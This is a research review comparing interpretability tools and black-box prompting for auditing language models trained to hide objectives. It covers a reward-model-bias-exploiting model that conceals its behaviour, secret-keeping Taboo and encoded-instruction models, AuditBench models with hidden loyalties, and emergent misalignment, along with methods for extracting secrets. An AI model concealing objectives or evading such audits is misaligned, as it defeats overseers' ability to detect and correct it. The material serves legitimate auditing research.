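The fullest published comparison of SAE lookup with a verbalizer uses an auditing game, in which an auditor investigates a model that researchers have trained to misbehave. The game comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). Its target has learned to exploit reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. Four human teams investigated the target without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model and its training data found the objective by discovering the few documents that described reward-model biases. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it.

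Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, had AI agents play the game and found that interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. Semantic search finds training documents by meaning instead of exact wording. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the target but failed with one whose training data lacked the documents about reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues draw the worrying conclusion that an SAE may work here as a complicated way of searching the training data.

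For their version of the game, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained in two stages. In the first, the model read invented documents about a paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. The biases included a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. In the second stage, the model learned to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

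They trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text that included none of the invented documents. Both tools read the same layer, just before the middle of the model, where Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found a feature for reward-model bias.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose because it had no knowledge of the original game. Depending on the condition, it could talk to the target, read SAE features or NLA descriptions, and search the training data. It had to identify the root cause of the misbehaviour and as many resulting behaviours as it could.

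Claude Opus 4.6 graded the final reports. A report passed if it established that the target knew about its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. Naming the Oxford study was enough, and so was evidence from the target's internals that it labelled its own behaviour as reward-model bias. A report failed if it correctly described the chocolate and the missing medical advice but not what connected them.

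### Win rates

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, gives the win rates for agents without training data. Those with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time. Those without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The other conditions changed which tool was useful:

| Training data the agent could search | Without SAE or NLA | Effect of the SAE | Effect of the NLA |
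|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wins under 3% | No reliable gain | Wins 12–15% |
| Pretraining corpus only | Search alone does well | No reliable gain | No gain |
| Pretraining and later training data | Worse than with the pretraining corpus only | No reliable gain | Higher win rate |

In a typical win without training data, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe and then ran the NLA over the response. Some of the NLA's descriptions, most often those at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, described the behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases". The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, so the agent could see a symptom in the SAE features but not the cause.

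This advantage applies only to finding the root cause. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of biased behaviours that agents found. Even with an NLA, an agent without training data failed at least 85% of the time, so an auditor would need many runs and a way to tell which report to believe.

The results also depend on the grading rubric. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues adapted theirs from Bricken and colleagues, adding a clause to credit evidence from model internals, which they thought the original undervalued. They adjusted the rubric until it matched their own grades on 22 reports, then froze it. The clause is reasonable, since an agent without training data could hardly win otherwise. But it favours the kind of statement that an NLA produces, and such statements can be false. Running the same audit on a model that has the same odd behaviours but never saw the Oxford documents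 would show how often an agent wins on a false claim.

### Whether the NLA had a head start

Both tools were trained on generic data, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues initialized the NLA from the audited model, so its weights already contained information from the documents about the fictitious study. An SAE has no comparable source of information, so it can learn a direction for reward-model bias only if generic text makes that direction useful.

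The NLA could therefore have supplied the detail about the Oxford study from its own weights, which is the same rival explanation as for PersonaQA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as NLA training eliciting knowledge that the audited model already had. This may be good enough for an auditor, because the NLA could have learned about the study only from the audited model. A mention of the study is then evidence about that model's training, even if the activation didn't carry the information.

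If the information came from the NLA's weights, the NLA won because it was a copy of the target that withheld less, and the result is little evidence of whether NLAs read activations better than SAEs do. Jakkli and colleagues saw something similar when Qwen3's oracle revealed censored facts without receiving any activations.

The activations do seem to have contributed, because the result depended on the layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained NLAs two thirds of the way through the model, where Lindsey and colleagues had found no feature for the reward-model concept. These NLAs often mentioned specific biases but never that concept. If knowledge in the weights were sufficient, the later layer should have worked as well. A more direct test would take activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 on the same prompts and give them to the NLA that succeeded. This looks feasible because Fraser-Taliente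 and colleagues report that NLAs seem to transfer between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they did not study this carefully.

The choice of layer is another reason for caution about the win rate. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have earlier work showing where to look, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a layer two-thirds of the way through the model for their other evaluations. Both tools were applied at the same layer, but only the NLA could benefit from that choice.

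Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that the choice of layer matters in other tests too. They trained an NLA only on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B and applied it to six models that were hiding a secret word. It revealed the word more reliably from early-layer activations than from layer 24. When they injected a concept at layer 12, the NLA also identified it better from layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24.

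A later version of the NLA reads 28 layers at once. It was more sensitive than the original on both tests and did about as well or better on the rest. A fair baseline for it would look up features in a separate SAE for each layer and merge the results into one list, since an SAE from one layer covers only part of what this NLA reads.

The amount of training can also favour either tool. Bazzani and Mossing trained their NLAs for 500 steps. All scores rose during the first 100 steps, but two later fell even as reconstruction kept improving. These measured whether the descriptions mentioned a plausible technique for a mathematics problem and whether they revealed the historical period of a book. In the auditing game, mentions of reward-model terms generally increased during training but spiked about halfway through, for reasons that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't understand. Comparing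 the NLA from that peak with an SAE that wasn't selected in the same way would exaggerate the difference between them.

An SAE takes less compute than an NLA. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. For the Gemma-3-27B NLA, reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100s. Encoding an activation with an SAE takes little more than one matrix multiplication, so an auditor can scan every token and read only the unusual ones. A comparison that gives both tools the same few positions removes this advantage.

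The missing experiment, which would settle the matter, would test Bricken and colleagues' better SAE, trained on the relevant documents, in the same game as the generic NLA, with the same auditor and rubric. Their published results can't substitute for it because they come from a different auditor, with different instructions and tools, and a different grader. So far, the evidence shows that an NLA beat an SAE that had little chance of learning the decisive concept. That handicap is realistic if nobody knows which documents to include, but a developer who can train an SAE on all of the model's data can avoid it.

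### Searching the training data

A developer with all of the training data can search it without any interpretability tool. In the auditing game, agents restricted to the pretraining corpus often found the Oxford documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model" or a similar term. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that NLAs were almost a distraction from this strategy.

Agents did worse when they could search the later training data as well, even though the pretraining corpus was still available. The auditor tended to treat the later stages as the source of misbehaviour, so it mostly searched there. A better search plan could have avoided this problem, so the NLA's gain in this condition may reflect a weak search strategy, with the descriptions supplying the phrase "reward model" that the agent should have tried anyway. Telling the agent to search each stage of training separately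 would make a stronger baseline with almost no extra work.

Search requires the developer's data, which outside auditors rarely have, and a query that resembles the relevant documents. The invented study was easy to find because it described the objective outright. Anthropic points out that in practice the responsible data may be extremely rare, or no specific data may be responsible. A verbalizer or an SAE could still help in such cases, but this game can't test that, because its target model learned the objective from documents written to teach it.

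### Feature lookup on ordinary behaviour

A concept such as reward-model bias stands out in a conversation about recipes because nothing in the conversation refers to it. Most behaviour that auditors want to explain has a less obvious cause. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues collected unexpected behaviours from real conversations and measured their causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B-IT misstated the range of the function randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30.

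In the test, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and predicted whether a given edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. Some agents could also query an SAE, an NLA or an Activation Oracle up to five times. On 1,294 such predictions about Gemma, these tools changed the AUC by the following amounts, compared with reading the transcript alone:

| Tool | Change in AUC with five calls | Range over all settings tried |
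|---|---|---|
| SAE feature lookup | −0.005 | −0.005 to +0.004 |
| NLA | −0.012 | −0.012 to −0.006 |
| Activation Oracle | −0.005 | −0.005 to −0.001 |

Every 95% confidence interval included zero. The settings differed in the number of calls and, for the SAE and the NLA, the number of positions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues also found no gain when they repeated the test with other predictor models and a second target, or when they had an AI agent work overnight on better prompts for each tool.

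The predictors used the tools. On the randomNum case, the NLA described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max". Karvonen, Ong and colleagues say in their blog post that this helped the predictor attribute the behaviour to the parameter names. Other outputs missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. Most outputs mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, which the transcript already showed, but didn't connect them. An NLA output stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

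A list of features is even less suited to describing such a causal link, because it contains no sentences. Even so, the SAE did no worse than the NLA here. Neither method added anything on this task, so the result doesn't establish that they are equally good. It does suggest that the NLA's win over the SAE in the auditing game depended on the target having a hidden concept that was absent from the conversation, as Fraser-Taliante and colleagues designed it to.

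### When the two tools agree

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used SAE features to check NLAs. They measured whether the features active on an activation supported the NLA's description of it, and generally found strong agreement. They added that agreement is hard to measure precisely, because NLA claims are often more specific than the broad concepts that features capture.

The agreement is reassuring about themes but is much weaker evidence about details, which NLAs often confabulate. For example, an NLA claimed that a text about Korean historical records mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a source that did not appear in it. A feature for Korean history would support only the general theme, but a lenient grader might count the whole claim as supported.

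A long list of broad feature labels can also match many descriptions by chance. An experimenter can estimate the rate of chance matches by comparing each description with the features from an unrelated activation, then subtract it from the measured match rate. The remaining agreement may still reflect only the topic of the input, which both the verbalizer and the SAE can recover from the activation.

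When an NLA and an SAE feature lookup find the same concept, their agreement can't show that the NLA is the better tool. In one of Anthropic's investigations, Claude Opus 4.6 solved an arithmetic problem, received a wrong result from a rigged tool and reported its own answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The researchers then traced the influence of SAE features on the response and found one for "ends with 91" that was active while the model read the problem. The features made the NLA's account more credible, but they also show that the SAE dictionary contained the key evidence.

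An NLA adds value over the features only when it makes true claims that they don't support. The auditing game provides one such claim, about the reward-model bias, which the researchers knew was true because they had trained the bias into the model. A broader test would collect unsupported claims from many descriptions and check them against independently established facts. It should also count the false claims, because an auditor has to investigate those too.

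## Comparisons on models trained to hide something

The reward-model-bias audit is one of several tests in which researchers train a model to know a secret but not reveal it. These tests suit verbalizers better than feature extraction does, because the researchers know the right answer and the answer doesn't appear in plain text in the prompt. The secret is either in the target model's weights, as in PersonaQA, or in an encoded instruction.

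The black-box baseline here is an attempt to get the target model to reveal its secret. Any verbalizer looks good against a half-hearted attempt, so the result depends heavily on how hard the experimenters tried.

### Three kinds of secret

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) introduced the secret-keeping models that later comparisons reuse. A Taboo model, based on Gemma 2 9B, plays a guessing game in which it gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never states it. The word never appears in the model's training data. A User Gender model, also based on Gemma, answers questions as if the user were a woman (or, in a second version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender.

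A Secret Side Constraint model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, receives an ordinary question and a second instruction in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as plain characters. It answers the question while following the instruction, for example by writing in the style of a telegram, but won't reveal what the instruction is.

Cywiński and colleagues first checked that the fine-tuned models had learned their secrets. On tasks that require the secret, these models did about as well as the original models did with the secret in their prompt.

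For each method, a smaller language model, the auditor, guessed the secret from one exchange with the target and whatever the method had extracted. The auditor was told what kind of secret to look for. It got one guess at the Taboo word, a choice between two genders, and five guesses at the encoded instruction. GPT-4 graded those five guesses by how close they were in meaning to the instruction, and only the best one counted, so the Side Constraint scores are average grades rather than percentages of correct answers. The main comparison uses "direct" prompts, which demand the secret.

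On all three tasks, the best black-box method was for the auditor to start a sentence in the user's message and have the target finish it. This may work because the secrecy training mainly affected how the model behaves as the assistant. The method can't be used in an ordinary chat window, because the target has to continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

### The oracle's scores

Karvonen and colleagues applied their Activation Oracles to these models without further training. They asked one question per task, such as "What is the secret word in this text?", and took the baseline scores from Cywiński and colleagues.

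| Task | Auditor sees only the exchange | Best white-box baseline | Activation Oracle | Best black-box method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 1% | 4% (logit lens) | 21% | 7% |
| User Gender | 50% | 87% (SAE feature labels) | 97% | 98% |
| Secret Side Constraint | 13% | 52% (tokens most similar to the activation) | 59% | 97% |

The oracle beats the best white-box baseline on every task, but it clearly beats all the baselines only on Taboo. Black-box prompting beats the oracle by 38 points on Secret Side Constraint and ties with it on User Gender. Using only the last ten activations raised the oracle's User Gender score from 97.0% to 99.5%.

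The oracle must have gotten information from the target's activations, because guessing can't explain its scores on Taboo and User Gender. There are 20 Taboo models, each with its own word, so an oracle that always gave the same word would score at most 5%. On User Gender, an oracle that always named the same gender would score 50%.

### Asking a Taboo model for a hint

The baselines score so low on Taboo partly because of the prompts. A target that refuses to reveal its word doesn't have to retrieve the word first, so its activations may not contain it. Cywiński and colleagues also tested prompts that ask for a hint, which the target can't give without retrieving the word. The auditor, a model with 4 billion parameters, guessed the word 42% of the time from the hint alone, and 84% of the time when it also saw the tokens the logit lens predicted from the target's activations.

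A small model reading one hint thus scores twice as high as the oracle on the direct prompts. The two scores come from different prompts and different sets of words, so they can't be used to rank the methods. But an auditor can choose the prompt, and asking for a hint is the obvious way to question a model that plays a guessing game. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a person or a capable model could uncover such secrets through conversation.

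They also found that the training had specifically suppressed the English word. Prompting for the word in another language made black-box methods notably better, but the 7% in the table doesn't include this improvement. Black-box prompting could therefore have come closer to the oracle on Taboo, or overtaken it, with little extra effort.

### An encoded instruction is still in the prompt

Anyone who recognizes Base64 can decode the secret in Secret Side Constraint from the prompt with one line of code, so Karvonen and colleagues are wrong to write that none of these secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone. Cywiński and colleagues chose Llama 3.1 8B as the auditor for this task because it can't decode Base64. They wanted the encoded instruction to stand for a trigger that looks harmless to whoever is inspecting the model.

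The oracle does not have this handicap. It starts from Llama 3.3 70B, which could decode some Base64 before the secrecy training. It might therefore succeed by text inversion, that is, by recovering the encoded string and decoding it itself.

Cywiński and colleagues ran the relevant control for their own methods, using ordinary questions with an encoded instruction attached. Tokens read from the fine-tuned model's activations raised the auditor's score from 24% to 49%, while tokens read the same way from the original Llama raised it only to 27%. Most of the gain in that test therefore came from the fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues report no such control for the oracle, so it is unclear how much of its 59% score also comes from that fine-tuning. They also give no score for a text-only model that can decode Base64, which would probably beat every method in the table.

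### Baselines borrowed from another paper

Karvonen and colleagues didn't rerun the baselines, so the scores in the table differ in more than the method. The Taboo baselines are averages over three words ("gold", "moon" and "flag"), while the oracle's suite has 20. The white-box baselines pass tokens or feature labels to an auditor with 4 or 8 billion parameters, while the oracle that interprets the activations has 9 or 70 billion. A stronger auditor might have inferred more from the same tokens. On Secret Side Constraint, GPT-4.1 also shortened the oracle's answers to the kind of phrase that the grader expected. But the baselines also had an advantage on that task, because their auditor had five guesses and the oracle was asked for only one answer.

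The choice of question is less of a problem. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each task and used the one that did better on separate validation prompts. Cywiński and colleagues also tuned their methods on validation data, so both sides of the comparison had some tuning.

The choice of activations has a much larger effect. A verbalizer trained only on the LatentQA questions scored 4.4% on Taboo with activations from the full prompt and 21.6% with just the activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. This difference is as large as the oracle's lead over the logit lens. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an auditor who doesn't know the secret would struggle to find the best tokens by trial and error, and recommend the full sequence as the default.

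The oracle is easier to use than the baselines. It needed one plain question, while the baselines needed pipelines of up to four steps that researchers had optimized by hand for each task. This supports using a verbalizer, at least when an auditor has the model's weights but no time to build a pipeline.

### Reruns of Taboo and User Gender

In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) reran two of the tasks with a new baseline that requires no training on activations. They stored 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with its surrounding text. For Taboo, their method takes one activation from the target and looks up the ten most similar stored activations. It then shows their texts to GPT-4o-mini, which names the common theme. For example, if the texts are mostly about the night sky, GPT-4o-mini might guess "moon".

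On all 20 Taboo models, the Activation Oracle scored 80%, retrieval 73% and an SAE feature lookup 51%. This result contradicts the abstract's claim that retrieval outperforms oracles at eliciting secrets. On User Gender, retrieval led with 94%, against 91% for the oracle and 72% for the SAE lookup.

Balasubramanian and Feizi used the oracle that Karvonen and colleagues had released, so its rise from 21% to 80% on Taboo doesn't reflect an improvement in the oracle itself. They asked the targets for hints and counted related words as correct, such as "music" for "song". They also read the activations at about three quarters of the model's depth, where Karvonen and colleagues had found the oracle weaker on secret-keeping tasks than at half depth, so the 80% may still understate what the oracle can do.

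On User Gender, the winning method was closer to a linear probe than to a search. The agent wrote 25 pairs of contrasting sentences about gender and averaged the difference between their activations to get a direction. It then compared the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's to see which way they had moved along that direction. The method works well if the auditor already suspects that the secret is the user's gender and has the original model.

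Balasubramanian and Feizi call the Taboo result "direct evidence" that the oracle's advantage is largely due to retrieval. But, as with probes, similar scores don't show that two methods use the same information. The experiment does show that most of these secrets can be found without training a verbalizer. It left out the logit lens, which had reached 84% on hint prompts when only the exact word counted. That earlier test, though, used three words and an auditor that could also read the hint. The experiment also had no black-box baseline, so the oracle's 80% can't be compared with asking for several hints and guessing.

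*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* rebuilt the Taboo task on Qwen3-8B with five words. When the targets gave hints, an oracle trained on the original model recovered the exact word 93% of the time. The activations came from the tokens of the target's reply, so the oracle could have inferred the word from the hint. That explanation is less likely because recovery was also strong when the targets produced uninformative text. Recovery was harder from a second group of models that had learned to refuse instead of giving hints.

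### An audit of emergent misalignment

In the secret-keeping tasks, the auditor knows what kind of secret to look for. Karvonen and colleagues also ran an audit in which the agent had no such clue and had to find out what fine-tuning had taught a model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-IT separately on risky financial advice, dangerous extreme-sports tips and bad medical advice, which gave six models. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model taught bad behaviour in one area also misbehaves on unrelated questions.

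The white-box baseline was the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) described in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. ADL runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompt and subtracts one set of activations from the other, so the difference reflects the fine-tuning rather than the prompt. It interprets this difference with Patchscopes, and also adds it to a model's activations and records how the generated text changes. A GPT-5 agent, which can also question both models, studies the results and writes a hypothesis about the fine-tuning.

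Karvonen and colleagues kept this agent but replaced the ADL results with ten oracle descriptions of the same kind of difference. The prompt asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and the question to the oracle was "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" A grader scored the agent's hypothesis from 1 (no valid information) to 5 (the topic and a clear statement that the training was unsafe and may have misaligned the model).

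Agents with either tool averaged about 2 out of 5, slightly above agents that could only question the models. A score of 2 means the agent roughly identified the topic, such as medicine or finance. The oracle needed no adjustment, whereas ADL required about 100 trial runs to find a suitable strength for the added difference. ADL relies partly on Patchscopes, so the audit largely compares one verbalizer with another.

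Karvonen and colleagues argue that 2 is effectively the highest possible score, because an agent can't report misalignment that a model doesn't have. Half of each model's training data was ordinary chat, which largely prevented emergent misalignment. Only Qwen3-8B trained on the financial data showed much of it, giving misaligned answers 18% of the time on ten test questions.

This argument doesn't account for part of the grading scale, under which an answer earns a 3 if it names the topic and hints that something is off about it. The models still gave bad advice within their field. An agent that suspected medical training could have asked a medical question and noticed that the answer was dangerous, and in some runs it had up to 50 interactions to do so. Elsewhere in the paper, Karvonen and colleagues say only that it is unclear whether higher scores were possible. If 2 is the maximum, the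 test can't distinguish a tool that barely suggests the topic from one that describes the training in detail. A scale based on how specifically the agent described the bad advice would have distinguished them.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

ADL works because fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. Minder and colleagues found that the change is often strongest in the first few tokens. All the tests in this section are therefore open to the objection that the verbalizer may be detecting a side effect of how the test was built. For example, if a researcher trains a model only on bad medical advice, signs of medicine may appear in its activations whatever the prompt is, and a verbalizer could report medicine for that reason. A secret that emerges during a model's normal training might leave no such trace.

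The usual remedy is to mix in unrelated data. Cywiński and colleagues added ten times as much ordinary chat as secret-related data because they feared that white-box methods would otherwise look "unrealistically effective". This probably weakens the traces, but we can't tell by how much from the scores alone.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* offers a partial check using two sets of Taboo models, one trained only on the game and the other on data that was half ordinary chat. It applied the logit lens to the average difference between each fine-tuned model and the original. In both sets, the secret word stood out clearly while the cooperative models were giving hints. The models needed the word to give a hint, so this isn't necessarily an artificial trace. On unrelated prompts, where they didn't need it, the word was much harder to find, and in some cases its rank was close to that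 of a shuffled-label control. In these models, then, narrow training didn't make the word equally readable on all prompts.

Narrow fine-tuning helps the logit lens, SAE lookup and ADL too, so it doesn't obviously bias a comparison between them and an oracle. It is a bigger problem for comparisons with black-box methods, which can't use a trace in the activations that doesn't affect the output. This objection applies most to the oracle's lead over prompting on Taboo.

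A persistent trace can also harm a verbalizer. When the same paper trained oracles on activations from a fine-tuned Taboo model, they became worse at finding that model's word. For cooperative models trained only on the game, the ordinary oracle found the exact word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different word and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same word. Perhaps an oracle learns to ignore information that is present in every training example but never part of the answer. Training an oracle on the model being audited may therefore make it worse at finding what that model hides.

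### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools in *AuditBench* on a much larger set of target models and with stronger black-box methods. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to adopt one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They made four versions for each behaviour, giving 56 models. Two versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from invented documents that described it. In each pair, one model then received ordinary training not to confess, and the other received a stricter kind that also penalized confessions.

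An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if at least one was correct. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The three best tools were all black-box and reached 51.6% to 58.0%. They use a second language model to write many varied prompts, have the target continue a partly written text or message, and return all the results to the agent.

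When the agent had the same kinds of black-box access but had to write each prompt itself, it succeeded 34.5% to 35.0% of the time, no better than with conversation. A comparison that includes only this weaker version would therefore underestimate black-box methods by about 20 points.

Activation Oracles were one of the two strongest white-box tools and beat ordinary conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours. SAEs and the logit lens helped little. White-box tools helped mainly on models trained on documents and given the milder secrecy training, where they averaged 46.9% against 40.2% for conversation. They made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations.

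The oracle may have been at a disadvantage. Sheshadri and colleagues gave it activations from 50 generic prompts, while the best black-box tools could adapt their prompts to whatever the agent suspected. A secret political loyalty may not be active in a model that is answering a general question. The test would be fairer if the second language model also chose the prompts for the oracle.

The results so far don't support one argument for verbalizers, that better secrecy training would help a model resist prompting but not methods that read its activations. The black-box gains did largely disappear on models that had learned from conversations and had the stricter secrecy training. But white-box tools that helped on easier targets often made the agent perform worse on the harder ones.

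The agent, rather than the tools, may have caused some of this failure. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that produced accurate evidence when tested alone didn't always help in an investigation, because the agent used them too little, couldn't separate useful output from noise, or failed to turn evidence into a hypothesis. The oracle gave five answers for every token position, most of them unrelated to the hidden behaviour.

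## Making the comparison fair: metrics, inputs, attempts and prompts

In AuditBench, black-box methods gained about 20 points when a second language model wrote the prompts. Smaller choices, such as the metric, the number of activations, the number of guesses that count and the wording of the question, can also reverse a comparison between a verbalizer and a baseline.

### Accuracy and AUC

Bauer and colleagues tested the original Activation Oracle on sycophancy by asking it whether the user's opinion had influenced a model's answer. Its accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance, but its AUC was 0.83. Oracles built on Qwen models often default to "No" regardless of the question. AUC can still be high in that case because it reflects how close the oracle came to answering "Yes", which accuracy does not measure.

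An invented example shows how this happens. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. Let $d$ be the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No", so the oracle answers "Yes" when $d$ is positive.

| Responses | Values of $d$ |
|---|---|
| Influenced by the user | −0.5, −1.0, −2.2, −3.0 |
| Not influenced | −1.5, −2.5, −3.5, −4.0 |

All eight values are negative, so the oracle answers "No" every time and is right in four cases, an accuracy of 0.50. For the AUC, we compare each influenced response with each uninfluenced one, which makes 16 pairs. The influenced response has the higher value in 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 13 of them, so the AUC is 13/16, or 0.81. Moving the cut-off from 0 to −2.3 would make six of the eight answers correct.

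A probe learns its cut-off from labelled examples, while an oracle's cut-off is a by-product of its training. Comparing their accuracies therefore favours the probe, and comparing their AUCs removes that advantage. But an auditor who asks the oracle about one response still gets "No", and needs some labelled examples to set a new cut-off that uses the signal behind that answer. A good comparison reports both the AUC and the accuracy after setting every method's cut-off on the same validation examples. This includes the text-only model, which may also default to one answer.

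Bauer and colleagues conclude that the near-chance results Jakkli and colleagues got on such tasks are "largely a calibration artifact". Poor calibration would explain low accuracy, but Jakkli and colleagues reported an AUC for sycophancy, which was 0.60 when the oracle received the whole response. An oracle's tendency to default to "No" doesn't lower an AUC computed from logits, though it would lower one computed only from the written answers.

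The small sample is a simpler explanation. Jakkli and colleagues used 20 responses, 10 of each kind, so an AUC of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.13. The 95% interval is roughly 0.35 to 0.85, which includes both chance and 0.83. Their probe reached 0.77, but they acknowledge that they scored it on its own training examples. The test is therefore weak evidence that oracles can't detect sycophancy.

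### How many activations, and from which layer

In Bauer and colleagues' backtracking test, the oracle needed about 20 activations to match the full-text baseline. Its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it was given only the last activation and 2.10 when it was given the last 50, so the number of activations an experimenter chooses can determine which method scores higher.

Bauer and colleagues explain that the relevant information is often spread over tens of tokens. They found that hallucinations fell roughly in proportion to the number of activations supplied. They now use at least 20 activations by default and recommend trying several window sizes in any comparison with a text-only model. But a longer window also makes the text easier to reconstruct, so a score that rises with window size isn't evidence of privileged information.

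The layer can matter even more. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on models that hide a secret word. On Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle named the word 6% of the time from activations halfway through the model and 41% from activations three quarters of the way through. No single depth worked for every model. On Gemma-2-9B, the oracle could read the word well at only one of its three training depths, a quarter of the way through.

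An experimenter who tried only the middle layer of Qwen3.6-27B might have concluded that the oracle had failed. A fair comparison uses the best layer for each method, including probes and SAE lookups, and chooses it on examples separate from those used to report results. Torrielli and colleagues used the same 20 words for both. That makes their scores slightly too high, although luck can't explain a gap of 35 points.

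Some oracles read several layers at once. Bauer and colleagues raised their benchmark score by giving their oracle activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one. Comparing such an oracle with a single-layer probe would credit the oracle for the extra input.

### Many attempts at one question

In Li and colleagues' tests on Llama, which has 32 layers, Patchscopes had 32 attempts at each item and needed only one to be right. LIT and the text-only model had one attempt per item.

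Suppose a method ignored the activation and guessed among ten equally likely answers. One guess would be right 10% of the time. The probability that at least one of 32 independent guesses is right is

$$1 - 0.9^{32} \approx 0.97$$

Patchscopes scored much lower than this in practice. On the PersonaQA-Fantasy attributes, which had at most ten values each, it averaged 0.35, about what four independent guesses would give. All 32 outputs come from the same model, prompt and activation, so they often repeat one another. Some may not contain a valid value, and the model may produce a few values more often than the rest.

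The formula therefore shows how generous the rule can be, but the actual guessing rate has to be measured, for example by using activations from other inputs.

A stricter rule can lower the score a lot. On athletes' sports, Patchscopes scored an average of 0.73 over 15 source layers when any of its outputs could count. It scored 0.16 when Li and colleagues took the activation from layer 15 and inserted it only at the verbalizer's first layer. Some of that difference may be due to the layers rather than the number of attempts. A fairer single score would use an insertion layer chosen on validation data, or the most common of the 32 answers. If the any-output rule stays, the text-only model should also get 32 attempts.

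The same issue arises when a verbalizer reads many tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript as showing awareness of being tested if the NLA description of at least one of 50 randomly chosen tokens indicated it. They call this rule arbitrary. If a grader wrongly flagged 1% of descriptions, and its errors were independent, the rule would flag about 39% of transcripts through these errors alone.

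The rule flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Any rule of this kind needs a control like this. A text-only model should also judge the transcript at the same 50 points, and one positive answer should be enough to flag it.

### The form of the answer

The 20-token limit in Li and colleagues' tests penalizes wordy text-only models, but verbalizers can also run out of tokens. In one example, LIT repeated most of a question about a battalion's country of origin and stopped at "is the", just before the answer.

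Raising the limit solves this problem, but a long output can contain the right answer by accident. When asked which company made a product, Patchscopes produced a passage that named Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo. With a long enough limit, a search for the correct name would have marked this passage correct if any of the three had made the product.

It is better to ask every method for a short answer and score only the first valid one. Torrielli and colleagues did this by scoring the first of the 20 possible secret words to appear in each output. They counted outputs with none of those words as wrong, including the 14% of Qwen3.6-27B's outputs that were empty. Reporting how many answers were empty, cut off or refused would show how much of a low score comes from formatting.

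They also tried a forced choice, in which the code scores each of the 20 words as a possible answer and picks the most probable. Accuracy rose on every oracle:

| Oracle | Free text | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |

At least 98% of the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words. The oracle wrote things like "secret" or "password", often copying a word from its question. When the experimenters ruled out such answers, the oracle gave the right word in 32% to 48% of these cases. The free-text score therefore underestimated what the oracle could extract from the activations.

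A black-box method would also benefit from the list. If a target gives a hint about its secret word, a reader who can choose from "gold", "song", "chair" and 17 others has a much easier task than one who must guess freely. Torrielli and colleagues compared only ways of reading the oracle, so their forced-choice scores can't be compared with black-box scores from free-text guesses.

### The wording of the question

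Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned NLA verbalizers to answer questions and found that simple rewordings raised or lowered their scores by up to 10 points. One of their examples compares "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second question suggests an answer, so a higher score could come from that hint rather than from better reading of the activation. A text-only model and a verbalizer without activations should get exactly the same wordings as the verbalizer being tested.

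Some low scores show only that a verbalizer didn't follow the question. In the same experiments, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained other oracles to reproduce the text before an activation. On one test, the oracles with the most of this training ignored the question and kept reproducing text. Reading a sample of the outputs is enough to catch this.

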